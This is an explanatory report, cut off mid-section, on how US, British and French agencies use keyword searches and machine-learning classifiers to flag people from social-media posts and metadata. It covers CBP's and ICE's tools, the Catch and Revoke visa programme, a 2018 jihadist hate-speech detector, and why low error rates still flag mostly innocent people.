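# Machine-learning classifiers in social-media surveillance: how people are judged from posts and metadata, how often wrongly, and what accountability would require

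## Which agencies use classifiers on social media, and what are they looking for?

Intelligence services, immigration and border agencies, police forces and some tax authorities carry out social-media surveillance, monitoring what people post online and the records their accounts leave behind. No staff could read more than a small fraction of what appears on the large platforms in a day, so these agencies buy or build software that picks out posts and people for officers to review. Critics object that the software mistakes jokes, quotations and political opinions for threats, and that the people it flags rarely find out. The agencies reply that they would miss real dangers without the software.

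Much of this software contains a classifier, a program that assigns an item such as a post, an account or a person to a category, or gives it a score, as a spam filter does with email. A surveillance classifier might sort posts into threats and non-threats, or rank travellers by how closely an officer should question them. Some classifiers apply rules written by a person, such as a list of alarming words, while a machine-learning classifier derives its rules from examples. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (Verhelst, Stannat and Mecacci, 2020) describes the procedure for counterterrorism. The developer assembles data about many people, such as year of birth, phone calls and the contents of emails, and labels each person according to whether an intelligence agency considers them a threat. The program finds patterns that go with the label and then applies them to people who have not been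 labelled. A flag is an output that singles out a person or post for attention or action.

Journalists and vendors often call both word lists and trained classifiers "AI", so the public record on any system needs careful reading. A contract for "AI-powered monitoring" may cover a program that estimates how dangerous someone is, or only a keyword search with machine translation.

### Content, metadata and dataveillance

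Content is what a message says or shows. Metadata is data about a message or account, such as the sender, recipient, time, place, device, number of followers and frequency of posting.

Suppose a nurse in Ohio writes on a public account, at 6:42 on a Saturday evening, "Great turnout at the march today. Same place next week!" and adds a photograph of the crowd. The words and the photograph are content. The metadata includes the account name, the time, the phone model, the follower count, the list of accounts that shared the post, and the location, if the nurse has left that setting on. One program could use the content to estimate the nurse's mood, identify the topic or match faces in the crowd, while another could use the metadata alone to place the nurse at the march and list likely associates.

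Even in this example, content and metadata overlap. If the nurse tags a friend, the friend's account name is part of the text and also records a link between two people. Verhelst and colleagues report a more basic problem, which the computer scientists Joan Feigenbaum and Jérémie Koenig raised in 2014: no rigorous definition separates metadata from data. For example, an email system treats the IP addresses of the sender and receiver, which are the numbers that identify their devices' connections to the internet, as metadata because they accompany the message. A router treats the same numbers as data because its job is to move traffic between addresses. What is protected by a law that covers content but leaves metadata open to collection therefore depends on which point of view its drafters adopted, and Verhelst and colleagues warn that agencies could use the ambiguity as a loophole.

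Roger Clarke, an Australian information systems researcher, named the wider practice "dataveillance" in a 1988 article, *Information Technology and Dataveillance*. The term means the systematic monitoring of people through the data they leave behind. Clarke distinguished monitoring an identified person, usually for a specific reason, from monitoring a large group to find which members deserve interest. Agencies today use the same commercial products for both, and the difference is whether an officer starts by typing a name or a topic.

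### From the Snowden disclosures to commercial tools

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents on its mass collection of communications. Verhelst and colleagues write that the NSA had gathered phone and email records in bulk, including those of millions of Americans, and that defenders often justified this by saying it had taken only metadata. They add that the United Kingdom, Germany, Sweden, France and the Netherlands ran programmes that tapped communications infrastructure directly.

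Public social media gave agencies a cheaper source that needed no wiretap, and companies began to sell tools for searching it. *Social Media Monitoring*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, describes how Los Angeles police searched for terms such as "BLM", "protest" and the names of people whom officers had killed. The company LookingGlass Cyber Solutions gathered information on more than 600 protests against the separation of migrant families. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) collected posts about Black Lives Matter events, including ones it expected to be peaceful. Two of its agencies also took up commercial search products. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which handles arrests and deportations inside the country, submitted Giant Oak Search Technology for privacy review in a DHS *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2023). Customs and Border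 Protection (CBP), which controls the borders and ports of entry, submitted Babel X for review in a separate DHS *Privacy Threshold Analysis*.

In 2018, ICE abandoned a more ambitious project, "extreme vetting" software that would predict whether a foreign visitor would become a terrorist, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. The center's history of ICE's monitoring also covers the agency's pursuit of Migrant Justice, a farm workers' group in Vermont. Agents used social media to follow the group's campaigns, map members' social circles and locate people for arrest. This did not require a classifier, but it shows that ICE was interested in activists and their networks well before the present contracts.

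### What the border agency's tool does

The clearest official description of a current American system is DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis* (2025), an entry in the department's inventory of its AI uses. CBP began operating the tool on 1 January 2025, after buying it from a vendor listed in the entry as NexisXplore. DHS classes it as "high-impact" natural-language processing, meaning software that handles human language.

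According to DHS, CBP uses the tool to find potential threats and "admissibility concerns", meaning reasons to refuse a traveller entry. The AI components detect and translate text, recognise objects and images, and show an analyst possible matches in a single interface, which replaces many separate manual searches. The analyst can use the results to find a person's other social-media accounts, or phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not know. The analyst then checks these against government databases for "additional derogatory information".

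The agency itself therefore documents its use of machine learning here, but for a narrower job than the phrase "AI threat detection" suggests. The software flags a passage of text, a picture or an account as possibly relevant to an officer's query, and the officer decides what it means. The entry doesn't describe scoring people for dangerousness. A match can send a traveller to further inspection and can count, as one item among several, in the decision on admission. DHS states that an officer reviews every result and that the output is never the sole basis for action. However, it also listed pre-deployment testing as still in progress for a tool already in use.

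Even if the tool never scores anyone, a wrong account match can add a stranger's posts to a traveller's file before anyone assesses them. DHS mentions only a milder error, that the AI "could potentially mis-label an object".

CBP also has access to Talkwalker, an AI-powered tool for tracking what people say online, under a July 2024 contract described in *Hootsuite could receive up to $2.8 million USD for contract* by BetaKit, a Canadian technology outlet. Talkwalker belongs to Hootsuite, a Vancouver company that sells software for managing social-media accounts. By January 2026, DHS had committed $1.1 million and spent about $454,000. In a notice quoted by Medicine Hat News (2026), the department says it will "only use" Hootsuite to run its own channels. That is hard to reconcile with buying a tool designed to track what other people say, although the contract record does not establish what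 CBP tracks with it.

### ICE's purchases

ICE has bought a larger collection of tools for several purposes. The news site 404 Media found that in September 2025 it paid the company Penlink $2 million for two of them, Tangles and Webloc. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools* (2026) describes what they do. Tangles works mainly on content. It detects faces in images and tries to identify them, classifies the sentiment of a target's posts into categories such as positive, neutral or negative, and lets the user put accounts on a watch list. Webloc works on metadata and lets an officer look up which phones were in a given place at a given time and where else those phones have been. ICE can query both tools without a warrant.

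Schwenk (2025), in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, reported another ICE purchase, from Zignal Labs, whose software the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use. Schwenk calls it an AI program, but that general description doesn't establish which functions ICE uses or what categories the agency sets.

Hootsuite's dealings with ICE show more clearly what the agency is looking for. The company dropped an ICE contract in 2020 after staff and users protested. MobileSyrup, drawing on the Globe and Mail, reports that Hootsuite won a $95,000 pilot project with ICE in September 2025 and discussed using its technology to monitor conversations and sentiment about ICE, including talk about enforcement actions in particular cities. By October 2026 ICE had a new Hootsuite contract. *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance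 questions* (Kimery, 2026) describes it as covering AI-powered monitoring, visual recognition and the analysis of historical data. Sentiment monitoring of this kind measures opinion. It can measure hostility across a city without identifying anyone, as companies routinely do for their brands, but the same software can also list the accounts whose posts were measured.

ICE wants leads on where to find people for deportation. Bennett's *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* describes a request to private contractors for a round-the-clock monitoring operation. NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*, which relies on contracting records that Wired obtained, reports a plan to place 12 contractors at a centre in Vermont and 16 at one in California. Work could start in May 2026. A flag at either centre would become a lead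 for a raid. The Arizona Daily Star quotes an October 2025 ICE request that lists the platforms contractors should search. The list includes Google+ and Myspace, which suggests that somebody copied it from an older document.

ICE is also considering a system that would search records beyond social media. *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* (Isenberg, 2026) reposts the opening of an October 2026 article by Michael Wriston and Mia Barragán about the planned system, which would search billions of communication records and combine live wiretaps, phone location data, email and financial records. ICE says that only one company can build it. If the purchase goes ahead, ICE could search telephone metadata and records of content together.

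### Threats and criticism in the same daily report

On 1 December 2026 the Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, published documents on an ICE programme aimed at people who post about ICE. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) adds details from the contract record. In a work statement marked final on 28 May 2025, ICE asked contractors to monitor "all social media activities" in real time on nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Bluesky. The contractor was to summarise negative references to ICE each day, sort posts about the agency by sentiment (positive, neutral or negative), and track a user's emotions, subjects and rate of posting over periods ranging from days to months.

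Sixteen companies bid. On 22 September 2025 ICE gave the order to Amivero, a small firm in Virginia, with a ceiling of $8,186,089 over three years. The office in charge is the Office of Professional Responsibility, which ordinarily investigates misconduct by ICE's own employees. Wilkins (2026) notes in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* that a second unit, Homeland Security Investigations, also has the job of looking for threats to the agency's work.

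ICE described what it wanted in more detail in an undated statement of objectives, apparently an earlier version of the same request. It wanted automatic alerts, real-time monitoring, "psychological profiles", a way to link a user's accounts across platforms, and face recognition to identify anyone making a threat. The contractor was to check each person who had made a threat for signs of a "proclivity for violence", including pictures of weapons and references to violent acts, but also "empathy or affiliation with a group which has violent tendencies". The daily reports were to count threats against leaders, employees and buildings and, separately, negative references to ICE. When the contractor identified a threat, it was to supply the person's full name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal history where it could find them. If it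 could not, ICE would accept a photograph, a possible school and possible relatives.

Parts of this text are old. The platforms to search include Vine and StumbleUpon, which both closed years ago, and The Intercept found that a nearly identical document from 2020 had led to a $5.5 million contract with a company named Barbaricum. Monitoring of "negative" posts therefore predates the present administration's deportation campaign, even if its scale has grown.

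The central dispute about this programme is whether ICE is looking for violent plots or for opinions, and the contract papers support both readings. The stated aim is to protect staff and buildings, and most of the tasks concern threats. But the papers also call for a running total of criticism, which an agency looking only for threats would not need. Jeramie Scott of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), quoted in EPIC's *Inside ICE's plan to monitor 'all social media activities'*, argues that ICE is using threats "as an excuse to go after people" who say things it dislikes. A DHS spokesperson has called any allegation that the department tries to suppress free speech "categorically FALSE". According to YAC News, agents from the office that runs the contract have tracked critics to their homes, a hotel and a polling station, and contractors compile dossiers on the people they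 flag. Lauren Regan, a civil-rights lawyer who has represented several people under investigation, said that their posts were rude but nowhere near true threats. Her clients' cases show that some flags concerned mere rudeness, but not what share did, because her clients are only the people who sought a lawyer.

The role of machine learning is only partly documented. ICE asked bidders for sentiment ratings and emotion tracking across nine platforms, and a contractor could hardly supply these at that scale without a trained classifier. But the request does not show what the winning bidder later used. In a privacy assessment it approved in August 2025, ICE stated that every tool in this work runs searches built on "threat-based keywords". If so, a keyword search does the first sorting, and any classifier works only on the results.

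### Catch and Revoke

The State Department, which issues visas, looks for opinions more openly. On 6 March 2025 the news site Axios reported that the department was launching "Catch and Revoke" with the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, to cancel the visas of foreign students who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. AI would review student visa holders' social media accounts for sympathy with Hamas expressed after its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Officials would also check internal databases, news reports and lawsuits by Jewish students. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), a database of US immigration measures, includes this report and later events.

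On 25 March 2025 ICE agents arrested Rumeysa Ozturk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University whose visa the State Department had revoked. She had co-written an opinion essay in the student newspaper criticising the university's response to demands from pro-Palestinian activists. At the end of the month Secretary of State Marco Rubio estimated that he had signed more than 300 letters revoking the visas of students, visitors and others because of their "foreign policy views or criminal activities". Hundreds of students received emails telling them to leave the country, and the Times of India attributed the emails to State Department reviews of social media. In September a federal judge ruled that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security had targeted noncitizens for protected political speech.

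It is much less clear that a classifier chose these people. According to court records made public in July 2025, a DHS team of intelligence analysts had compiled dossiers on about 100 foreign students and scholars. Canary Mission, an anonymously run website with a human-compiled list of pro-Palestinian academics and activists, had already flagged more than 75 of them. The Washington Post later reported that about ten analysts had orders to look for crimes and immigration violations, and especially for anything that might count as "pro-Hamas". Ozturk's essay appeared in a newspaper, not on social media. Automated review of the many other visa holders remains possible, but the evidence that Catch and Revoke used AI is the March 2025 press report, whereas sworn testimony documents the work of human analysts.

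UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which the United Automobile Workers and two other unions filed in a New York federal court in May, makes a wider claim. It alleges that the State Department and DHS use automated technologies and AI to watch the online expression of millions of noncitizens who are lawfully in the country. The unions have the burden of proving this. Their account of what the government looks for has stronger support, because it cites officials' own statements. The views they list include "hostile attitudes" towards American citizens, culture or government, alleged antisemitism under a contested definition, and comments making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. In July 2025 the White House adviser Stephen Miller wrote that officials were working continuously to revoke or deny the visas of foreigners who "espouse hatred for America".

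Visa vetting widened over the same period. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens* lists two directives to consular officers among related measures. The first, of 25 March 2025, told them to review the social media of all student-visa applicants for links to terrorism, and the second, of 11 September, told them to take "appropriate action" over speech about Kirk's killing. In August 2025 US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that decides on work permits and naturalisation, announced that it would weigh "anti-Americanism" in applications. In December 2025 the State Department extended its online checks to applicants for H-1B visas, which go to skilled workers. "Every visa adjudication is a national security decision," it wrote at the time, as quoted in the Arizona Daily Star. The two directives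 assign the task to consular officers and do not by themselves show that software reads the posts. But the criteria have broadened from support for a terrorist organisation to an attitude towards a country, which is a much vaguer category for a person or a program to apply.

### The United Kingdom and France

British agencies have been more open about their plans for AI than about particular systems. In 2021 GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper on the ethics of AI. In it, GCHQ proposed using machine learning to map human-trafficking networks, search chat rooms for evidence of child grooming and detect faked media. Anything flagged would go to an analyst. The paper did not specify which of these uses were already running.

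The Counter Disinformation Unit, a civilian team that the government renamed the National Security Online Information Team in 2023, monitored false narratives on public social media and could refer posts to platforms for removal under the platforms' own rules. Ministers maintained that it tracked trends, not individuals, but files that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained in 2023 contained posts and articles by named politicians, journalists and academics who had criticised pandemic policy.

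French law authorises automated sorting, and it specifies the target and what happens after a hit more exactly than American contract papers do. Under the Intelligence Act of 2015, the prime minister can order telecommunications operators to run automated processing on their networks to detect connections that might reveal a terrorist threat. The processing may use connection data but not the content of messages, and it may not identify anyone at first. If it produces a hit, the prime minister can authorise the services to identify the person after an independent commission gives its opinion. The statute covers automated processing in general and does not require machine learning.

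France's budget law for 2020 lets the tax and customs authorities collect what users have openly published on social media and other online platforms, to find undeclared businesses, smuggling and false claims to live abroad. A 2021 decree includes a learning phase in which officials develop the detection tools, so the legal text itself provides for machine learning. Flags go to the relevant tax or customs service, which must corroborate them. Tax officials can check a flag against other traces of the activity, such as sales and bank payments, whereas an officer who must decide whether a post shows hatred of America has no comparable record.

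### Why the agencies automate

Agencies most consistently cite the volume of data as their reason for using classifiers. In its inventory entry, DHS describes CBP's tool as a solution to the problem of "quickly analyzing vast amounts of open-source and social media data". GCHQ similarly argued in 2021 that analysts needed help with data that was growing in quantity and complexity.

If an agency may look for threats on public social media, it needs some mechanical way to choose which posts its staff will see. An average of 15 full-time staff work on ICE's contract with Amivero. If each of them read one post every ten seconds for eight hours without a break, they would read 43,200 posts a day, while users of the nine platforms publish hundreds of millions. A crude keyword search is one way to choose, but a trained classifier could in principle discard many of the irrelevant posts that the search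 would pull in.

The agencies' other reason is safety. In 2019 CBP justified monitoring public posts as a way to protect staff and facilities from natural disasters and violence (*New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security*, 2019). ICE cites threats that began online and escalated into attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. DHS says death threats against officers have risen 8,000 per cent since Donald Trump returned to office, but when asked it withheld the annual count behind the figure, YAC News reports. An 8,000 per cent rise could be from one threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100, and the two would call for very different programmes.

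Neither the volume of posts nor the threats against officers settles what the software should search for. The volume explains why ICE would want a machine to find a death threat, but not the daily count of negative references. YAC News reports that Mary Ellen Callahan, a former chief privacy officer of DHS, has said that threats against officers do not justify collecting personal information wholesale.

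## How does a system get from posts and metadata to a flag on a person?

The path from a public post to an officer visiting its author can have eight steps: collection, identity resolution, translation, feature extraction, scoring, a threshold or ranking, an analyst's queue, and action. Agencies rarely publish all the steps for one system. The fullest record is of Giant Oak Search Technology (GOST), which DHS began using in 2014, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Database for Finding 'Derogatory' Online Speech*. A contract for GOST ended in August 2022, but ICE has since asked other contractors for many of the same steps.

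Sami Haddad, an invented visa applicant, is an engineer from Tunis. His public account has 2,000 posts about football, work, video games and the war in Gaza, none of which threatens anyone or praises violence.

### Collecting the posts and finding the person

An agency can start its collection with a person or a set of words. ICE started with people in its visa work. According to the privacy review of GOST that DHS approved in June 2019, staff uploaded a spreadsheet with 30 to 50 data points on each subject, such as date of birth, phone number, email address and course of study. GOST searched the open web, pages the company had saved in case search engines dropped them, and databases the company subscribed to. ICE did not know all of those databases. Some applicants supply their account names themselves, and the Brennan Center (2025) opposed a DHS proposal to collect account names from more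 than three million people a year.

GOST did not bypass privacy settings, so it did not collect private messages or restricted posts. Sami's file could therefore contain his public side of an argument without his friends' replies. A keyword search loses more, because it misses threats phrased in other words and no later step can recover them. Collection can also pick up too much. ICE asked its threat-monitoring contractors to find deleted messages, which puts withdrawn remarks alongside ones people still stand by.

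Identity resolution means deciding which accounts and records belong to the same person. DHS wrote that ICE used Social Security numbers for this purpose, but many foreign applicants do not have one, and social-media accounts do not display them. Names are a poor substitute because a clerk can spell Haddad with one d in the middle or two, and many men share the name. The documents that 404 Media obtained mention work with the company to "refine the system's ability to filter various Arabic naming conventions". If the program attaches a namesake's account to Sami's file, it can flag him falsely even if every later step works correctly. GOST's users had to check that each result concerned the right person, and they could run face recognition on the images the search returned.

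Posts in other languages are translated next. Translation tends to flatten dialect, wordplay and tone, and it can also add meaning. Just Security's *Advances in AI Increase Risks of Government Social Media Monitoring* recounts that in 2023 Instagram users found the word "terrorist" in the platform's English version of some Arabic profiles. The originals had combined "Palestinian", the Palestinian flag and a common phrase meaning "praise be to god". A program that searched the English text would have found an alarming word that nobody wrote. ICE asked its contractors to supply both the original and a translation of any foreign-language threat. This lets someone who reads the language catch such a mistake, but it does not help with threats that the translation concealed.

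### Turning a post into a score

A feature is a measured property of a post, account or person, such as the presence of a word, the hour of posting or the number of followers. The program bases its score only on the features it receives, so if the developer has not included the message that a post replies to, that message cannot affect the score.

The simplest scoring method is a keyword list. For GOST, ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility chose words that might imply violence towards the agency, along with the names of leaders under threat, and received a daily report of posts containing them. 404 Media reported that CBP's tool from the Australian company Fivecast looks for "risk terms and phrases" in several languages. Anyone can read a keyword list and see why it caught a post. But the same list will catch both a death threat and a remark about a video game, an example Just Security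 uses in calling many monitoring tools rudimentary.

In a supervised text classifier, a program works out the weight of each word from labelled examples. A label is the category that somebody has assigned to an example and that the program treats as the correct answer. Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini (2018), in *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences*, explain that the designers choose the features and categories, while a learning algorithm produces the rule that connects them. The algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the mistakes they cause on the labelled examples. In a linear classifier, the resulting score is

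score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each x is the number of times a feature occurs, each w is its weight, and b is a starting value. Suppose that training has produced weights of +1.6 for "bomb", +0.9 for "airport" and −1.2 for "film", with a starting value of −2.0 and zero for all other words. The agency flags every post that scores above 0. "That film was the bomb" scores −1.6 and passes. "This airport is the bomb" scores 0.5, and an analyst receives a traveller's compliment as a possible threat.

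The weights record which words tended to appear with the label in the training examples, whatever the reason. Scantamburlo and colleagues point out that a filter that worked on spam from 1995 might fail on emails from 2017. The slang and slogans in social-media posts change at least as fast as spam does.

A classifier can score metadata in the same way, using posting times, places visited or links to accounts that an agency already watches. For such mixed data, developers often use a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each apply a series of if-then rules and whose results are counted as votes. Police in Durham, England, used 509 such trees in their Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which predicted reoffending from 34 facts about an arrested person, and the NSA's SKYNET programme scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan from their phone records. In surveillance, the features often include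 a person's contacts. GOST drew a "social graph" of family and known associates, and ICE asked its threat-monitoring contractors for charts linking a person to other suspects. A link on such a chart does not show the reason for the contact, so Sami's cousin, his landlord and a journalist he once corrected would look alike if they all appeared as lines from his name.

A general language model can classify posts without labelled examples of the category. An officer or contractor writes an instruction, such as "Decide whether this post supports a terrorist organisation", and the model returns an answer, sometimes with a score or a reason. The definition of the category depends on the wording, so changing "supports" to "expresses sympathy with" can change who gets flagged without anyone retraining the model. If the operator supplies context, the model may use more of it than a word list does,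 but the agency still needs labelled cases to find out how often the answers are right.

### A jihadist hate-speech detector from 2018

*Automatic Detection of Online Jihadist Hate Speech* (De Smedt, De Pauw and Van Ostaeyen, 2018) documents a supervised classifier from the first search to the final test. The technology is outdated, but the paper gives the kind of detail that agencies leave out.

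The researchers found 367 Twitter accounts by searching for words such as *kuffar* (unbelievers) and then checking usernames, pictures, places and friends. They collected 49,311 tweets from these accounts and labelled them HATE. For the SAFE category, they took 35,166 tweets by 66 users, including reporters and imams, who discussed subjects such as Islam, Iraq and Syria without hate speech. They also added 15,000 random tweets on any topic.

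Their features were sequences of three characters. *Kuffar* becomes "kuf", "uff", "ffa" and "far", so the program can also recognise the variant *kufr* by its first three letters. A support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two categories, learned from 45,000 tweets of each kind. The researchers trained it on two thirds of the data and tested it on the remaining third, repeated this process for a total of three rounds, and reported an accuracy of 82 per cent.

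Their error counts are more informative than the accuracy figure. Over the three tests, the program flagged 8,708 of the 45,000 safe tweets, a false positive rate (the share of items outside the category that get flagged) of about 19 per cent. It missed 7,252 of the 45,000 hateful ones, a miss rate of 16 per cent.

The researchers also ran the program on 5,000 messages from jihadist Telegram channels and reported 80 per cent accuracy. Because every message came from those channels, the test measured only how many the program caught, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 per cent. Another test mixed 50 jihadist manifestos with 450 harmless Wikipedia articles. The program was 86 per cent accurate overall, but it flagged 40 of the manifestos and 60 of the articles, so most of the texts it flagged were harmless. De Smedt and colleagues warned that their main test used equal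 numbers of hateful and safe tweets, whereas in real life there are thousands of safe tweets for each hateful one. They proposed using the program to decide what a moderator or investigator should inspect first.

### Where the labels come from

In the 2018 study, De Smedt and colleagues picked out accounts by hand and collected their tweets, so the labels describe the accounts better than the individual tweets. A printed sample includes one user telling another "No problem" and a remark about somebody coming back. The researchers say they double-checked both sets of tweets, but any harmless reply left in the HATE set would have trained the program to treat similar replies as hateful.

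How they found the accounts also shaped the result. They searched for *kuffar*, and later found that 98 per cent of tweets containing *kuffar* or its variants belonged to the HATE set. The figure for *umma*, the worldwide community of Muslims, was 90 per cent. But about half of all the tweets in the collection came from suspected jihadist accounts. Among everyone who writes *umma* in a day, the share would surely be far lower.

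An agency looking for future attackers has a harder problem because it has few confirmed cases. De Smedt and colleagues gathered most of their tweets after ten attacks. By their own descriptions, those attacks involved roughly fifty attackers, but their classifier needed 45,000 examples in each category. Developers therefore use substitutes that are easier to collect.

One substitute is analysts' opinions. GOST's users gave images a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and DHS states that selecting a result as valuable changed how the program ranked future searches. If analysts at one office keep choosing posts about Gaza, such posts will rise in the ranking, and the analysts will find more of them to choose. The ranking comes to reflect what interested the analysts, whether or not any of it led to a real threat.

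Earlier watchlists have a similar weakness. An agency may have listed someone on thin evidence, but the training data treats the listing as the correct answer. In the counterterrorism procedure that Verhelst and colleagues describe, for example, the labels record whom an intelligence agency considers a threat. Suspended accounts are a third source of labels. Twitter reported in 2016 that it had suspended more than 125,000 accounts for endorsing terrorism, and said in the same statement that platforms had to make "challenging judgment calls based on very limited information and guidance". A classifier trained on those suspensions would reproduce the judgement calls with no record of how uncertain they were.

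The Durham police had better labels for their tool because they used 104,000 past custody cases and recorded whether each person committed a serious offence, a lesser one or none in the following two years. No comparable records exist for "hostile attitudes" or "proclivity for violence". For CBP's current tool, DHS lists social media, news sites and the vendor's own data as training material, but does not say who labelled it or what definitions they used.

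### Dataminr and the people behind the software

Some tools sold as machine learning have depended on people typing in search words. In 2020, The Intercept's *Twitter Surveillance Startup Targets Communities of Color for Police* reported on Dataminr, a New York company that sold alerts drawn from Twitter to police forces and the Pentagon. One of four anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the company's work recalled, "They kept saying 'the algorithm' was doing everything," but "it was actually mostly humans".

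According to these sources, staff whom the company called "Domain Experts" ran keyword searches and scrolled through posts. They looked for gang members without formal training or an agreed definition, relying on hashtags, apparent gang signs and weapons in photographs, which could be years old. The company also had them set up searches for particular housing projects and streets, mostly in poor neighbourhoods with large minority populations. One source described a loop in which staff built searches around biased keywords, police tweeted about the crimes, and staff then picked up those tweets as new material.

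Dataminr rejected any suggestion that its alerts were related to race, and said that AI alone generated 97 per cent of them. It gave no separate figure for alerts to police. Both accounts could be accurate if the company automated most of its alerts for news organisations and businesses while people did much of the work on alerts for police. Four anonymous sources cannot establish the proportion, but they show that buying an "AI" product did not guarantee that software made the selection.

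Dataminr has since changed its technology, or at least how it describes it. 404 Media's *The AI Tools CBP Is Using to Scan Social Media* quotes the company as saying that it runs on more than 50 of its own language models and other large models, trained on an archive of events going back over 12 years. The archive covers the years the former insiders described. If it includes alerts that staff wrote by hand, their hunches may remain in the training data as labels, even though nobody types the keywords any more. CBP, which has a contract with Dataminr, told 404 Media that it does not use the tool for vetting or for processing travel applications.

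### From 2,000 posts to one person

The text classifiers above score posts, but agencies act on people, denying them visas or sending officers to their homes. Even a correct judgement of a post can lead an agency to misjudge the person who wrote it. Someone may write an ugly sentence in anger and never hurt anyone, while a person planning an attack may post only holiday pictures. ICE's threat-monitoring contractors have to draw conclusions about a person from a post whenever they profile someone who wrote a threatening one.

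A system that scores people automatically needs a rule for adding up the posts. Suppose that Sami's 2,000 harmless posts go through a classifier with a false positive rate of 1 per cent per post, far better than the 2018 detector achieved on tweets. It will flag about 20 of them. (At that detector's rate, the number would be about 390.)

If one flagged post is enough to flag the person, Sami will almost certainly be flagged. Assuming that each post is equally likely to be misjudged and that the errors are independent, the chance that all 2,000 pass is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. For a false positive rate p and n posts, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 1 per cent, someone who has posted only 69 times has an even chance of being flagged. Cutting the rate to one in 10,000 would still leave Sami with an 18 per cent chance.

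Other rules distribute the errors differently. The table gives the chance that a harmless person is flagged under three rules, assuming the same 1 per cent rate per post.

| The system flags a person who has | 200 posts | 2,000 posts | 4,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 1 flagged post | 87% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| at least 30 flagged posts | almost 0% | 2% | 96% |
| at least 1.5% of posts flagged | 32% | 2% | under 1% |

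Requiring 30 flagged posts protects Sami but would still flag anyone who posts twice as much. A rule based on the share of flagged posts corrects for that but is erratic for people who post little, because three mistakes among 200 posts are enough to flag someone. Both of these stricter rules can also miss real threats. A man who makes one credible death threat among 2,000 ordinary posts would be flagged under the first rule but under neither of the others. An agency that wants to prevent violence therefore has to choose between flagging nearly every active user and overlooking a rare but real threat, unless its classifier can also score how serious each post is.

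Assuming that errors are independent makes the software look better than it is. In practice mistakes cluster, since a program that misreads one joke about a video game will probably misread the next. An average error rate of 1 per cent can therefore mean no false flags for one person and 100 for another who writes in an unfamiliar dialect. More people would then escape the first rule, but those who were caught would have long lists of flagged posts that seem to confirm one another.

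### The threshold, the queue and the action

The threshold is the score above which the system flags a post or person. Lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones, so the choice depends on which mistake an agency would rather make. Durham's developers made that choice openly with senior officers. They considered it worse to rate a future serious offender too low than to rate a harmless person too high, and the finished tool rated people too high about twice as often as too low. ICE asked its threat-monitoring contractors to identify people whose language "has reached a level of concern", but did not define that level.

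GOST scored results from 0 to 100 for relevance to the user's mission. It could rank results by score and send an alert when a score crossed a threshold. DHS wrote that ICE staff would set these alerts for some visa applicants from selected consular posts instead of actively vetting them, so anyone below the threshold would get no human attention. A ranking, by contrast, always puts someone at the top, even when nobody in the pool is dangerous.

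Flagged items enter an analyst's queue. An officer may discard mistaken flags at this stage, but the way they are presented can make this hard. In the keyword reports that GOST produced for the Office of Professional Responsibility, the officer received a screenshot of the post and the account name, without the surrounding conversation. Some plans also allow little time for review. The Brooklyn Eagle describes deadlines "measured in minutes" in ICE's proposal for round-the-clock monitoring. If Sami's file reaches an analyst under these conditions, the analyst sees 20 alarming posts in a row and may never look at the other 1,980. Only the items that an analyst selected went automatically into a GOST report.

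The action may be another search, an interview, a refused visa or a visit. ICE's visa investigators mainly used GOST to find out where people were, and copied what they learned into a case system called LeadTrac and a separate database. By then, the file may present a doubtful score as a plain statement. ICE did ask its threat-monitoring contractors to summarise how they had worked out a person's identity, which at least gives an officer something to check.

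CBP's tool is rated "high-impact." Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) traces the term to a federal definition, under which the output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The department says the output is never the sole basis, but a wrong match can still weigh heavily in a decision as long as the file contains something else.

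Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, experienced the last step in June 2026, when two ICE agents approached her at the polling site where she was working and gave her a written warning about one of her posts. The post identified Jonathan Ross, the agent who fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis. *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the agents asked her to delete the post and sign the notice, and that she refused. DHS later alleged that she had published Ross's home address, which she denies. Prosecutors have reportedly not charged her. She has filed a public records request for the evidence behind the warning. It is still unclear whether a classifier, a keyword search or a person first picked out her post.

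## Why can a low error rate still flag mostly the wrong people?

Suppose an agency screens 1.5 million foreign students for people who are planning violence, and 150 of them are. Its classifier finds 90 per cent of the 150 and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 135 students correctly and about 15,000 wrongly. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged students are planning violence.

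This happens because plotters are so rare. The base rate, the share of the screened population that belongs to the category sought, is here 150 in 1.5 million, or 0.01 per cent. One per cent of the nearly 1.5 million harmless students is far more people than 90 per cent of the 150 plotters.

### Working out precision

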